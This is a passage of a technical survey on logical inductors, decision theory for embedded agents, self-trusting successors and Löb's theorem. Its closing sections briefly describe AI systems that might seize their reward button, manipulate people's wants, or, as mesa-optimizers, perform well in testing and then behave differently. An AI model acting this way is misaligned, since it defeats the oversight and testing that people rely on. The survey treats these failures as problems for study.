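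Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that are computable only in the limit, and their objection applies to logical inductors too, which their paper does not discuss. Statisticians also rely on results that hold exactly only for infinitely large samples, but they often know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. Without such a rate, Mercier and colleagues argue, a value computable only in the limit is as useless to a finite reasoner as one that arithmetic cannot define. This seems too harsh for logical inductors, whose prices are definite numbers on every day and which no efficient trader can exploit in the long run. But it is a fair objection to relying on any particular price, because the theory gives a user no way to tell whether enough days have passed for that price to be reliable.

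## What do logical inductors provably learn, and can they guide decisions?

The logical induction criterion only rules out unlimited profit at limited risk, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive from it many theorems about how the prices must eventually behave. Some theorems concern mathematics, and others concern the inductor's own prices, including its future ones. An agent could try to choose actions by using a logical inductor to predict what each would lead to, but the theorems do not guarantee sensible predictions about actions the agent never takes.

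### Prices settle and become consistent

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, written P_∞(φ). To see why, suppose that the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could then profit as follows:

- When the price is below 45 cents, it starts to buy. At 40 cents or less, it buys enough to bring its holding up to one share.
- When the price is above 55 cents, it starts to sell. At 60 cents or more, it sells everything it holds.
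- Between 45 and 55 cents, it does nothing.

The orders change gradually with the price, as the continuity rule requires. The trader never holds more than one share, so it can lose at most 45 cents. It gains at least 10 cents on each share it buys and resells, so if the swings never ended, its profits would grow without limit.

The limits also obey the laws of probability, a property called coherence:

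- P_∞(φ) is 1 if the axioms prove φ and 0 if they refute it.
- P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

Suppose two such sentences, φ and ψ, settled at 20 and 30 cents, but "φ or ψ" settled at 40. A trader could sell one share each of φ and ψ for 50 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 40. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, these holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

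A program can easily reach the right limit for theorems by pricing each sentence at 0 until it finds a proof, then raising the price to 1. The more useful results concern prices before a proof is found.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose that a program can write the nth sentence of a list in a time polynomial in n, and that every sentence on the list is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

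P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞

They call this provability induction. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be as long as one likes.

For example, let g be a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. They can prove it for any particular input, because one can run g and check the output. If running g on input n takes 2^n days, proving the sentence for day 30 this way will take about a billion days. But an inductor that has learned the pattern by day 30 already prices that sentence near $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

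Even if the inductor cannot predict which of the three numbers g will output, its day-n prices for "g(n) = 0", "g(n) = 1" and "g(n) = 2" must eventually add up to about $1. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together.

Programs that never halt are harder, because the axioms may be unable to prove that they never halt. In that case, the limiting price of "this program halts" is above 0. However, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0. The same pattern holds for the consistency of arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" goes to 1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that sentence.

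### Frequencies and calibration

The result about distant digits of π holds for any efficiently generated list of provable or refutable sentences that looks random to traders. If a fraction p of the sentences are true, then P_n(φ_n) → p.

When a calibrated forecaster prices many statements at about 80 cents, about 80 per cent of them are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the days on which the price of φ_n lies between a and b. If there are infinitely many such days, and the frequency of true sentences on them converges, its limit lies between a and b.

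The frequency of true statements does not always converge. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit is even. The right price is 50 cents throughout. Each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones put together, so after a true block at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true, and after a false one only about 10 per cent or fewer are. A good forecaster will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. Here the calibration theorem guarantees only that the frequency keeps returning close to the price range. A stronger version of the theorem about frequencies still shows that the price goes to 50 cents, using only selections spread out enough for earlier answers to arrive.

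Calibration is also easy to fake. If half of a forecaster's statements are certainly true and 60 per cent of the others are, pricing everything at 80 cents gives perfect calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false, and let w_i be any efficient rule for selecting statements, with infinite total weight. The rule may use the market's own prices. The average error is

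Σ w_i · (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i

If this average converges, it converges to 0. So if an efficient rule can separate the certain statements from the others, the inductor can't keep both groups at 80 cents.

### Prices for sentences about prices

A logical inductor's sentences can refer to its own prices. Suppose φ_n costs 73 cents on day n. In the long run, the sentence "today's price of φ_n is between 70 and 80 cents" must then cost close to $1 on the same day. In symbols, the theorem about self-knowledge is roughly

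P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") → 1 on days when the price is clearly between a and b, and → 0 on days when it is clearly outside

"Clearly" means by more than a small margin, which can shrink to zero over time. The margin matters for sentences like χ, which is true if and only if its own price today is below some threshold. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of the threshold it is on. To traders, the price must appear to be just below the threshold about 80 per cent of the time. If it appeared to be below more often than that, they would buy χ, and if less often, they would sell it.

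The inductor's prices also fit with its expectations about its later prices. Let f(n) be a later day and let E_n be the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ_n)) → 0

If the inductor gives equal probability to a later price of 90 cents and one of 50 cents, today's price should be about 70 cents.

This alone does not amount to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 1/2 and is certain that its later self will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. The expected later probability is still 1/2, so the equation holds, but the reasoner thinks its later self will be completely wrong. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly,

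P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

Even if today's price is 20 cents, today's price conditional on the later price being above 95 cents is at least about 95 cents.

Self-referential sentences require an exception. Let φ be "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price will be 50 cents or more, φ is false, so its price conditional on that should be near 0. The precise theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. The present inductor therefore gets only imprecise information about the later price, which isn't enough to price such sentences more accurately than the later inductor does.

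Ordinary logic does not allow the corresponding kind of trust because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The inductor's weaker, probabilistic trust avoids this limit, but it applies only to later prices from the same algorithm, not to those of a redesigned successor.

### Doing better than Solomonoff's mixture

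Logical inductors can predict observations as well as mathematics. We can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, where b_i stands for "the ith observed bit is 1" and the axioms contain nothing about these symbols. The probability of the string 011 is then the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C above zero and every string x,

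P_∞(x) ≥ C · ξ(x)

where ξ is Solomonoff's universal mixture. As with the mixture's own guarantee, it follows that the total log loss of the limiting prices exceeds the mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits, here log₂(1/C).

A simpler theorem shows that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose, for example, that the price went to 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, a third at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

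No constant makes the inequality hold in the other direction. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of bit strings that assign true or false to every sentence of arithmetic consistently with Peano's axioms. The universal mixture gives this set probability zero, because otherwise a coin-flipping program could produce one of these strings with positive probability, which is impossible. The mixture's own guarantee still holds, because it covers only lower semicomputable hypotheses, and the limiting prices are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

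A program can compute a logical inductor's prices on any given day, but no program can compute their limit exactly. The comparison with Solomonoff's mixture applies only to that limit, so a logical inductor may predict much worse than the mixture for a very long time.

### What the theorems do not guarantee

Like the criterion itself, these theorems give no date by which mistakes will stop. Most of them describe the price of the nth sentence in a sequence on day n, as n grows, so they do not show that the price of any particular sentence is reasonable today.

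Early prices can also be inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 the inductor prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, because it has not yet learned how "and" works in this case. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100 per cent.

The inductor also has no mechanism for concentrating on one question. A mathematician who wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true would look for related facts. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another algorithm could allocate computing time, using a logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be related, but they call this idea speculative.

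Another gap is reasoning about what would follow from a false mathematical statement. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, its negation was known to be contradictory, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor may have reasonable conditional prices before it sees the proof, but no theorem guarantees this.

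Such questions come up whenever an agent knows its own program. A deterministic program outputs only one action in a given situation, so the statement that it outputs a different action is mathematically false. But to choose well, the agent has to consider what would happen if that statement were true. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call this kind of reasoning logical counterfactuals and treat it as one of two promising directions for decision theory.

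### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But if it is certain that it will take the $5, the usual formula for a conditional probability divides by zero:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

An agent might instead use proofs to make decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

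The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof, see that 5 is greater than 0 and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
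3. The second half is true too, because the agent does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is always true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The theory can prove this by following the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent could search for the shortest proofs first and choose its action based on those. This works in the simple case, where the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if the outcome is harder to calculate, those proofs get longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

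A logical inductor's probabilities avoid the division by zero whenever the agent is not certain what it will do, but they can still be wrong about the action it does not take. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the choice every day and takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5.

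The construction uses conditional bets, which have no effect if their condition is false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet that the probability of φ given ψ is above 0.3, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.3 shares of ψ. If the market's conditional probability is 0.3, the two trades cost nothing overall. If ψ then turns out to be false, both kinds of share are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

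Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It uses conditional bets to set the expected payoff at about $5 if the agent takes the $5, and at about $0 if it takes the $10. The agent compares these numbers and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing, so it can repeat this every day. Other traders may have better estimates, but they have too little wealth to move the price, and they can't make money from a bet whose condition is never true.

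This shows only that some logical inductors fail, and one might object that a trader with so much wealth is unusual. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat replies that researchers look at worst cases because the market's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely. Eisenstat also points out a fix for this particular problem. If the inductor's prices are always logically consistent and it gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, it can use the proved fact that taking the $10 pays $10. But the fix does not help when the agent cannot prove the consequences of its actions in the time available, and agents need probabilities mainly in such cases.

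### Learning from occasional exploration

The agent could get evidence about both actions by sometimes taking the one it doesn't prefer. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $5 if the price of "I take the $5" is below some small number ε, and likewise for the $10. Otherwise, it compares expected payoffs as before.

The rule makes the exploration unpredictable to the inductor. If the agent prefers the $10, then "I take the $5" is true exactly when that sentence's price is below ε, so the sentence behaves like χ. Its price stays close to ε, and traders cannot predict on which days the agent will explore. If they could, the market might treat those days as a special case and learn nothing from them about other days.

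Exploration makes the wealthy trader lose money, because the trader's false bets about taking the $10 take effect whenever the agent takes it. Garrabrant reports that the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

As with the exploring variants of AIXI, the obvious drawback of exploration is that the agent may try disastrous actions. Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who will not steal. A rare, random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though an applicant who stole as a regular policy would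 never get the job.

Garrabrant makes this precise by adding a bonus to the choice between the two bills. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the price of "I take the $5". Suppose ε is 1 per cent. An agent that usually takes the $5 has a price of about 0.99 and gets about $104 on an ordinary day. An agent that usually takes the $10 has a price of about 0.01 and gets about $11. But on any given day, the price is the same whichever bill the agent takes, because the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore. So taking the $10 always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it and loses most of the bonus.

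The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict this and still cooperates, so the agent does better by defecting. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting.

Demski and Garrabrant do not offer a solution. An agent that relies on what it learns from exploration gets cases like these wrong, but if it ignores that information, it has no guarantee of realistic beliefs about the actions it avoids. They note that people have no trouble taking the $10, and conclude that human decision-making involves something researchers do not yet understand.

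### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

Another approach is to choose a whole policy in advance instead of one action at a time. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its situation.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice has a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. So before drawing, she would want to commit to never showing her card, but after drawing a low one,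 she is tempted to show it.

Garrabrant shows that an agent guided by a logical inductor has the same weakness. In this version, the agent knows a random bit b that is hidden from a much more powerful predictor. The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If b is 1, it also gets a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. Against an accurate predictor, this pays $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. But when b is 0, the agent can't get the bonus, and when b is 1, its choice doesn't affect what it would have done if b were 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 in both cases and gets only $10. If it could foresee this, it would want to change its own decision procedure.

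A Bayesian agent can avoid the problem by going back to its prior, which gives a probability to every possibility, and choosing the best policy from there. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its early prices are crude and it improves them through trading, not just by conditioning on new facts. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed this as a major open problem in 2019.

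It is also unclear how much mathematical knowledge an updateless agent should set aside, that is, which earlier state of knowledge it should decide from. Suppose a reliable stranger says: "I would have paid you $100 if the trillionth digit of π were odd, provided you would pay me $10 if it were even. It is even." Before anyone had calculated the digit, agreeing to this deal was worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent might pay. But it would seem foolish to pay if the bet were about the third digit, which is well known to be 4.

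More recent work on updateless agents has tackled the narrower problem of how an early inductor could answer questions that come up only later. On any day, an ordinary logical inductor sets sensible prices for a limited number of sentences, whereas an agent that makes just 50 yes-or-no observations could face about 10^15 different situations. The inductor also can't price one sentence by itself. Traders may base their orders on any other price, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together.

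One proposed repair sorts sentences into levels by length. A trader who bets on a sentence may look only at prices on the same level or lower ones, from the same day or earlier. It must also decide how much money to spend on each level and how much to carry up to the next. The algorithm can then find any one price by solving a finite number of finite problems, even long after the day in question. In effect, a later agent can compute what its earlier self would have believed about a sentence that the earlier self never considered. However, technical problems have so far prevented a full updateless agent built this way from behaving sensibly.

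## What can each model say about an agent inside its world?

Demski and Garrabrant divide the study of embedded agents into four problems:

- **Decision theory** concerns how an agent should choose when its choice is itself a fact about the world. It cannot simply look up the outcome of every action, because the world contains only the action it actually takes.
- **Embedded world-models** concern how an agent can represent a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. The agent has no room for a complete description of such a world, so the truth is not among its hypotheses.
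- **Robust delegation** concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor that still serves the agent's goals. The successor may be a new machine, or the same agent after it has learned and grown.
- **Subsystem alignment** concerns how to stop the parts of an agent from working against the whole. A part may pursue its own ends because someone gave it a narrow task, or because a search produced it and nobody designed it.

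The three models compare as follows:

| Model | Computing power assumed | What it can reason about | What must already be true of the world | Strongest guarantee | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited; even nearly optimal choices are only known to be limit-computable | Any world that an ordinary program can generate | An ordinary program generates it, and the agent stands outside it | Accurate predictions of reward for the policy it follows | Itself, and other agents as powerful as itself |
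| Reflective-oracle agents | Unlimited; exact choices are limit-computable with a suitable oracle | Worlds that contain agents like themselves | A program with the oracle generates it, and all the agents share that oracle | Play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game | Any limit on thinking |
| Logical inductors | Finite each day, but enormous | Mathematics, programs, observations and their own prices | Only that the statements they receive as proved are consistent | No polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk | Goals and actions |

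Logical inductors assume the least about the world, but they only assign probabilities to logical sentences, so an agent that uses one still needs a rule for choosing actions. None of the models explains how an agent can trust a redesigned successor, keep its goal when its concepts change, or control parts of itself that have their own goals. Assuming unlimited computation hides much of the difficulty, because an agent that can calculate everything rarely needs successors, rough concepts or specialised parts.

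### A world larger than any hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the exact physics and starting conditions of its universe and still be too small to predict more than roughly what will happen. Bayes' rule is then hard to apply, because the agent cannot calculate the probability of an observation under a hypothesis.

Logical induction helps here, because a trader can profit from a single regularity without a model of the whole. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a series of groups of seven sentences, where exactly three in each group are true but it is difficult to tell which. The inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3 long before it can identify the true sentences. If a proof then refutes a sentence priced at 40 cents, the other six prices must rise by about 40 cents in total. Much physical knowledge has this form, such as a conservation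 law, which fixes a total but not how it is divided.

The world may also contain too much detail for an agent to store. People cope by using high-level models, such as a weather forecast based on pressure and temperature instead of molecules. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probability theory has no good account of how to move between levels, or of what to do when they contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the high-level model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. AIXI does not have this problem, because an agent that can calculate what every particle in a table will do does not need the concept of a table.

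No one knows how well the theory holds when the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations of their agents, such as neural networks, will probably lose the grain of truth. They leave open whether the predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly. MIRI identifies another problem for bounded agents, which cannot update in the full Bayesian way. The usual defence of Bayesian updating is that without it, an agent's actions on Monday may work against its actions on Tuesday. A bounded agent therefore cannot assume that its later self will carry out its plans.

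### Approving a successor

AIXI would gain nothing from a better processor, and Meulemans and colleagues make a similar point about their own ideal agents, whose predictions are already exactly Bayesian. More reasoning adds computation but no new observations, so it can help only an imperfect predictor, just as pencil and paper help only someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers at sight.

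A bounded agent has reason to improve itself, and it must judge improvements whose results it cannot predict in detail. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses a route in advance and trusts their later self to handle the details.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that relies on proofs for this trust. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof in some formal system T that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid.

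Now suppose the component suggests that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design, which also accepts proofs in T. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's default action is at least as good as the agent's own default.
2. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as the agent's default, and the replacement is safe.

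The agent has to carry out this argument inside T, and the third step is the obstacle. By Löb's theorem, which also produces the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it also proves P. In symbols, with □ for "T proves",

□(□P → P) → □P

For the argument to work, T would need the third step for every statement of the form "this action is at least as good as the successor's default". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove all these statements, so the default would be the worst possible action. If T had the third step for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

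*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises the theorem by saying that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can still prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, but not of all of them together.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares add that the machine has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than making no change, because it cannot rule out that its present proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the unchanged machine might by luck approve the best possible action.

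### Too much trust

Giving the agent the missing principle as an axiom could lead to the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with an agent that wants to press a button but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step, where it will either press the button or find a proof that it will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

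An agent that uses only ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately. Being unable to trust a successor is a serious limitation, but here it prevents a mistake. A good solution must allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

One partial solution gives each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later system add the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can approve no more successors. In 2013 Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound systems, each of which implies that what the next one proves is true. This holds only for statements that a program could check one case at a time, such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world".

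*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy game in which a program must always accept chocolate and choose successors that won't make it lose. The program approves a successor if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. It can approve an exact copy of itself, because a program can't lose in fewer steps than itself. A simpler rule approves a successor if Peano arithmetic proves "if I am a winner, so is my successor". That rule approves every loser, for much the same reason that the proof-searching agent takes the $5 bill.

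These methods suit failures that happen at a definite step. A task that an agent puts off forever never fails at any particular step, so the designer has to penalize delay, for instance by discounting later rewards. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the endless sequence to discounted rewards, but they consider the general problem open.

The difficulty remains when computing power is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

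### What self-trust in logical inductors changes

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors have a form of self-trust: they can defer to conclusions they have not yet reached without becoming inconsistent. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is expressed in probabilities rather than proofs.

But this trust does not extend to a successor with a different design. It also covers only beliefs, so a successor could have accurate beliefs and use them to pursue a different goal.

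*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. The results concern updateless agents and assume that the world does not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, except through what it does.

If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, there is a short proof that it cannot do better by modifying itself, because any policy that involves self-modification produces the same behaviour as some policy that does not. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

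Another of their theorems concerns an agent that chooses each action separately. It knows that it will use the same decision rule later, but not which actions the rule will select. Under several assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption limits each modification to a single later response. Another requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Requiring this is close to assuming the trust that the theorem is meant to explain. They present the results as preliminary sketches.

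They hope to replace such assumptions with a theory of bounded reasoning based on logical induction, but size is again an obstacle. The agent would have to plan for every list of prices it might later hold, and a sentence describing even its current list is far longer than any sentence on that list.

Even a safe agent may build an unsafe successor. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which take a trusted set of actions and choose at random from the fraction f that they estimate to be best. If the average error in the agent's estimates across the set is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is at most c/f. With c = 0.001 and f = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. Choosing this way makes extreme mistakes less likely, but a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer too.

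### Goals when concepts change

AIXI's goal is to receive high rewards, whatever the world is like. If its programmers reward it by pressing a button, it may get more reward by taking control of the button than by doing what they want.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, which applies its current utility function to the outcomes it predicts instead of trying to obtain high scores later. Suppose a box scores outcomes from 0 to 10, and the agent could rewire it to always give 10. An agent that maximises the box's future output would rewire it. Dewey's agent uses the current box to score a world where the box has been rewired, and that score may well be 0.

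Somebody still has to specify the utility function, unless the agent can learn it from people. Demski and Garrabrant note that to learn it, the agent would first need a reliable way to identify people in its model of the world. The agent might also find it easier to change what people want than to provide what they already want, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

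A goal about the world also depends on the agent's concepts. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. A machine built then to increase the caloric in a room would have had no clear way to pursue its goal once it learned that no such fluid exists. A person who wanted a warm room would keep the fire going. Demski and Garrabrant call it an ontological crisis when the things an agent values are missing from its better model of the world.

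They suggest that people usually avoid this because they value things like friends and houses, which belong to high-level models. Physicists can revise their account of matter without affecting anyone's friendships. It is less clear what should happen to a person's values if the high-level concepts changed.

None of the three models deals with this problem. AIXI's reward means the same thing whichever program best explains its percepts, so a change of concepts cannot disturb its goal. The same is true of reflective AIXI, and logical inductors have no goals. Orseau and Ring do score what happens in the world, as when their agent in the Game of Life tries to preserve its heart. But they can define the heart as a pattern of cells only because they already know what that world is made of. A designer with unlimited resources could in principle specify in advance how to score every possible world,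 but the designer of a bounded agent has to use the concepts available at the time.

### Parts that pursue their own ends

AIXI evaluates every course of action directly, so it never has to delegate part of the work. A bounded agent must divide up its tasks, and a part with a narrow task may do it in a way that harms the agent's other goals. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent to raise money, and the subagent might propose a plan that makes a lot of money by destroying the world.

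Giving each part the entire goal would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work. The agent could instead reward a part when it appears to be doing well, but the part may then learn to look successful without succeeding. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs, another acts, and the agent uses the beliefs to judge how well the actions are working. If the acting part becomes much more capable, deceiving the part that forms beliefs may be easier than achieving the goal.

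Logical inductors have a version of this problem. Their traders seek profit, which usually improves the prices. But in the five-and-ten problem, the wealthy trader's false bets about what would happen if the agent took the $10 keep the agent taking the $5. The agent therefore never tests those bets, and the trader loses no money on them.

A part of an agent can also have goals that nobody gave it. If an agent searches a large enough range of programs for one that performs well, it may find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. To be selected, it only needs an objective that agrees with the agent's in the cases the agent checks. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but people want many other things and use contraception. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might perform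 well during testing to be selected, then behave differently afterwards.

Testing alone can't rule this out in general. Suppose a program should only ever print 1s, a single 0 would be a disaster, and the tester can watch the output but not read the code. To be certain that an L-bit program is safe, the tester would have to wait longer than the longest time any L-bit program can print 1s before its first 0. This time grows faster than any computable function of L. The average over all L-bit programs does too, because even if only one of them takes that long, its time divided by 2^L still grows faster than any computable function.

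This is a worst case. Shorter programs deserve somewhat more trust because they have less room for a hidden exception. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the problem would be easy if the tester could understand the code, but the programs that machine learning produces are often hard to analyse.

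## Why study models no computer can run, and how far have bounded versions come?

Researchers study models such as AIXI and reflective oracles, which nobody intends to implement, to find out which problems would remain if computing power were unlimited. Critics reply that intelligent behaviour is hard because computing power is limited, so a theory should include that limit from the start. Attempts at bounded versions now provide some evidence on both views.

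### Problems that speed would not solve

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that seemed to play chess. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess move does not follow necessarily from the previous move. A faster machine would not have helped Poe write a chess program, because he did not know what it would have to calculate.

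Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied the missing idea in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Score a finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The value of any earlier position p is then

f(p) = max_m [ −f(p_m) ]

where p_m is the position after move m, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of possible games is finite. A program could therefore work back from the endings to the opening position. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, calls f the perfect evaluation function. Two players who could calculate it would finish every game before the first move, with a resignation or an agreed draw.

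No real computer can search the whole tree. Shannon then described programs that look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas to get to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The essay *unbounded analysis* concludes from this history that a solution that needs unlimited computing power may be decades away from a practical one. It also concludes that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the problem is.

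*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) uses this as a test for choosing research problems. Answering questions about pictures passes, because a bounded version of AIXI would learn to do it given enough computing power and a tamper-proof scoring box. Making as much diamond as possible fails, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. AIXI runs its hypotheses without examining their contents, which is enough when the goal is a number it receives as a percept. To count diamonds, an agent would have to find the carbon atoms inside a hypothesis, and keep finding them after it had learned to model the world in terms of protons and electrons.

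MIRI also imagines a programmer who objects that nobody could run a theorist's model. The theorist answers that the aim is to understand something that also applies to programs people can run. Probability theory is the usual precedent. Hardly anyone builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but the theory explains why a system that initially gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn it.

*Unbounded analysis* describes the dangers of this method. Nobody can run the model, so mistakes that a test would have exposed may survive. A theorist can also easily assume away the difficulty by accident. For example, if an agent has to decide whether to trust a successor, the theorist might let it simulate the successor exactly. That removes the problem only by requiring the successor to be smaller than the agent, when the interesting successors are the more capable ones.

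### The case for starting with limits

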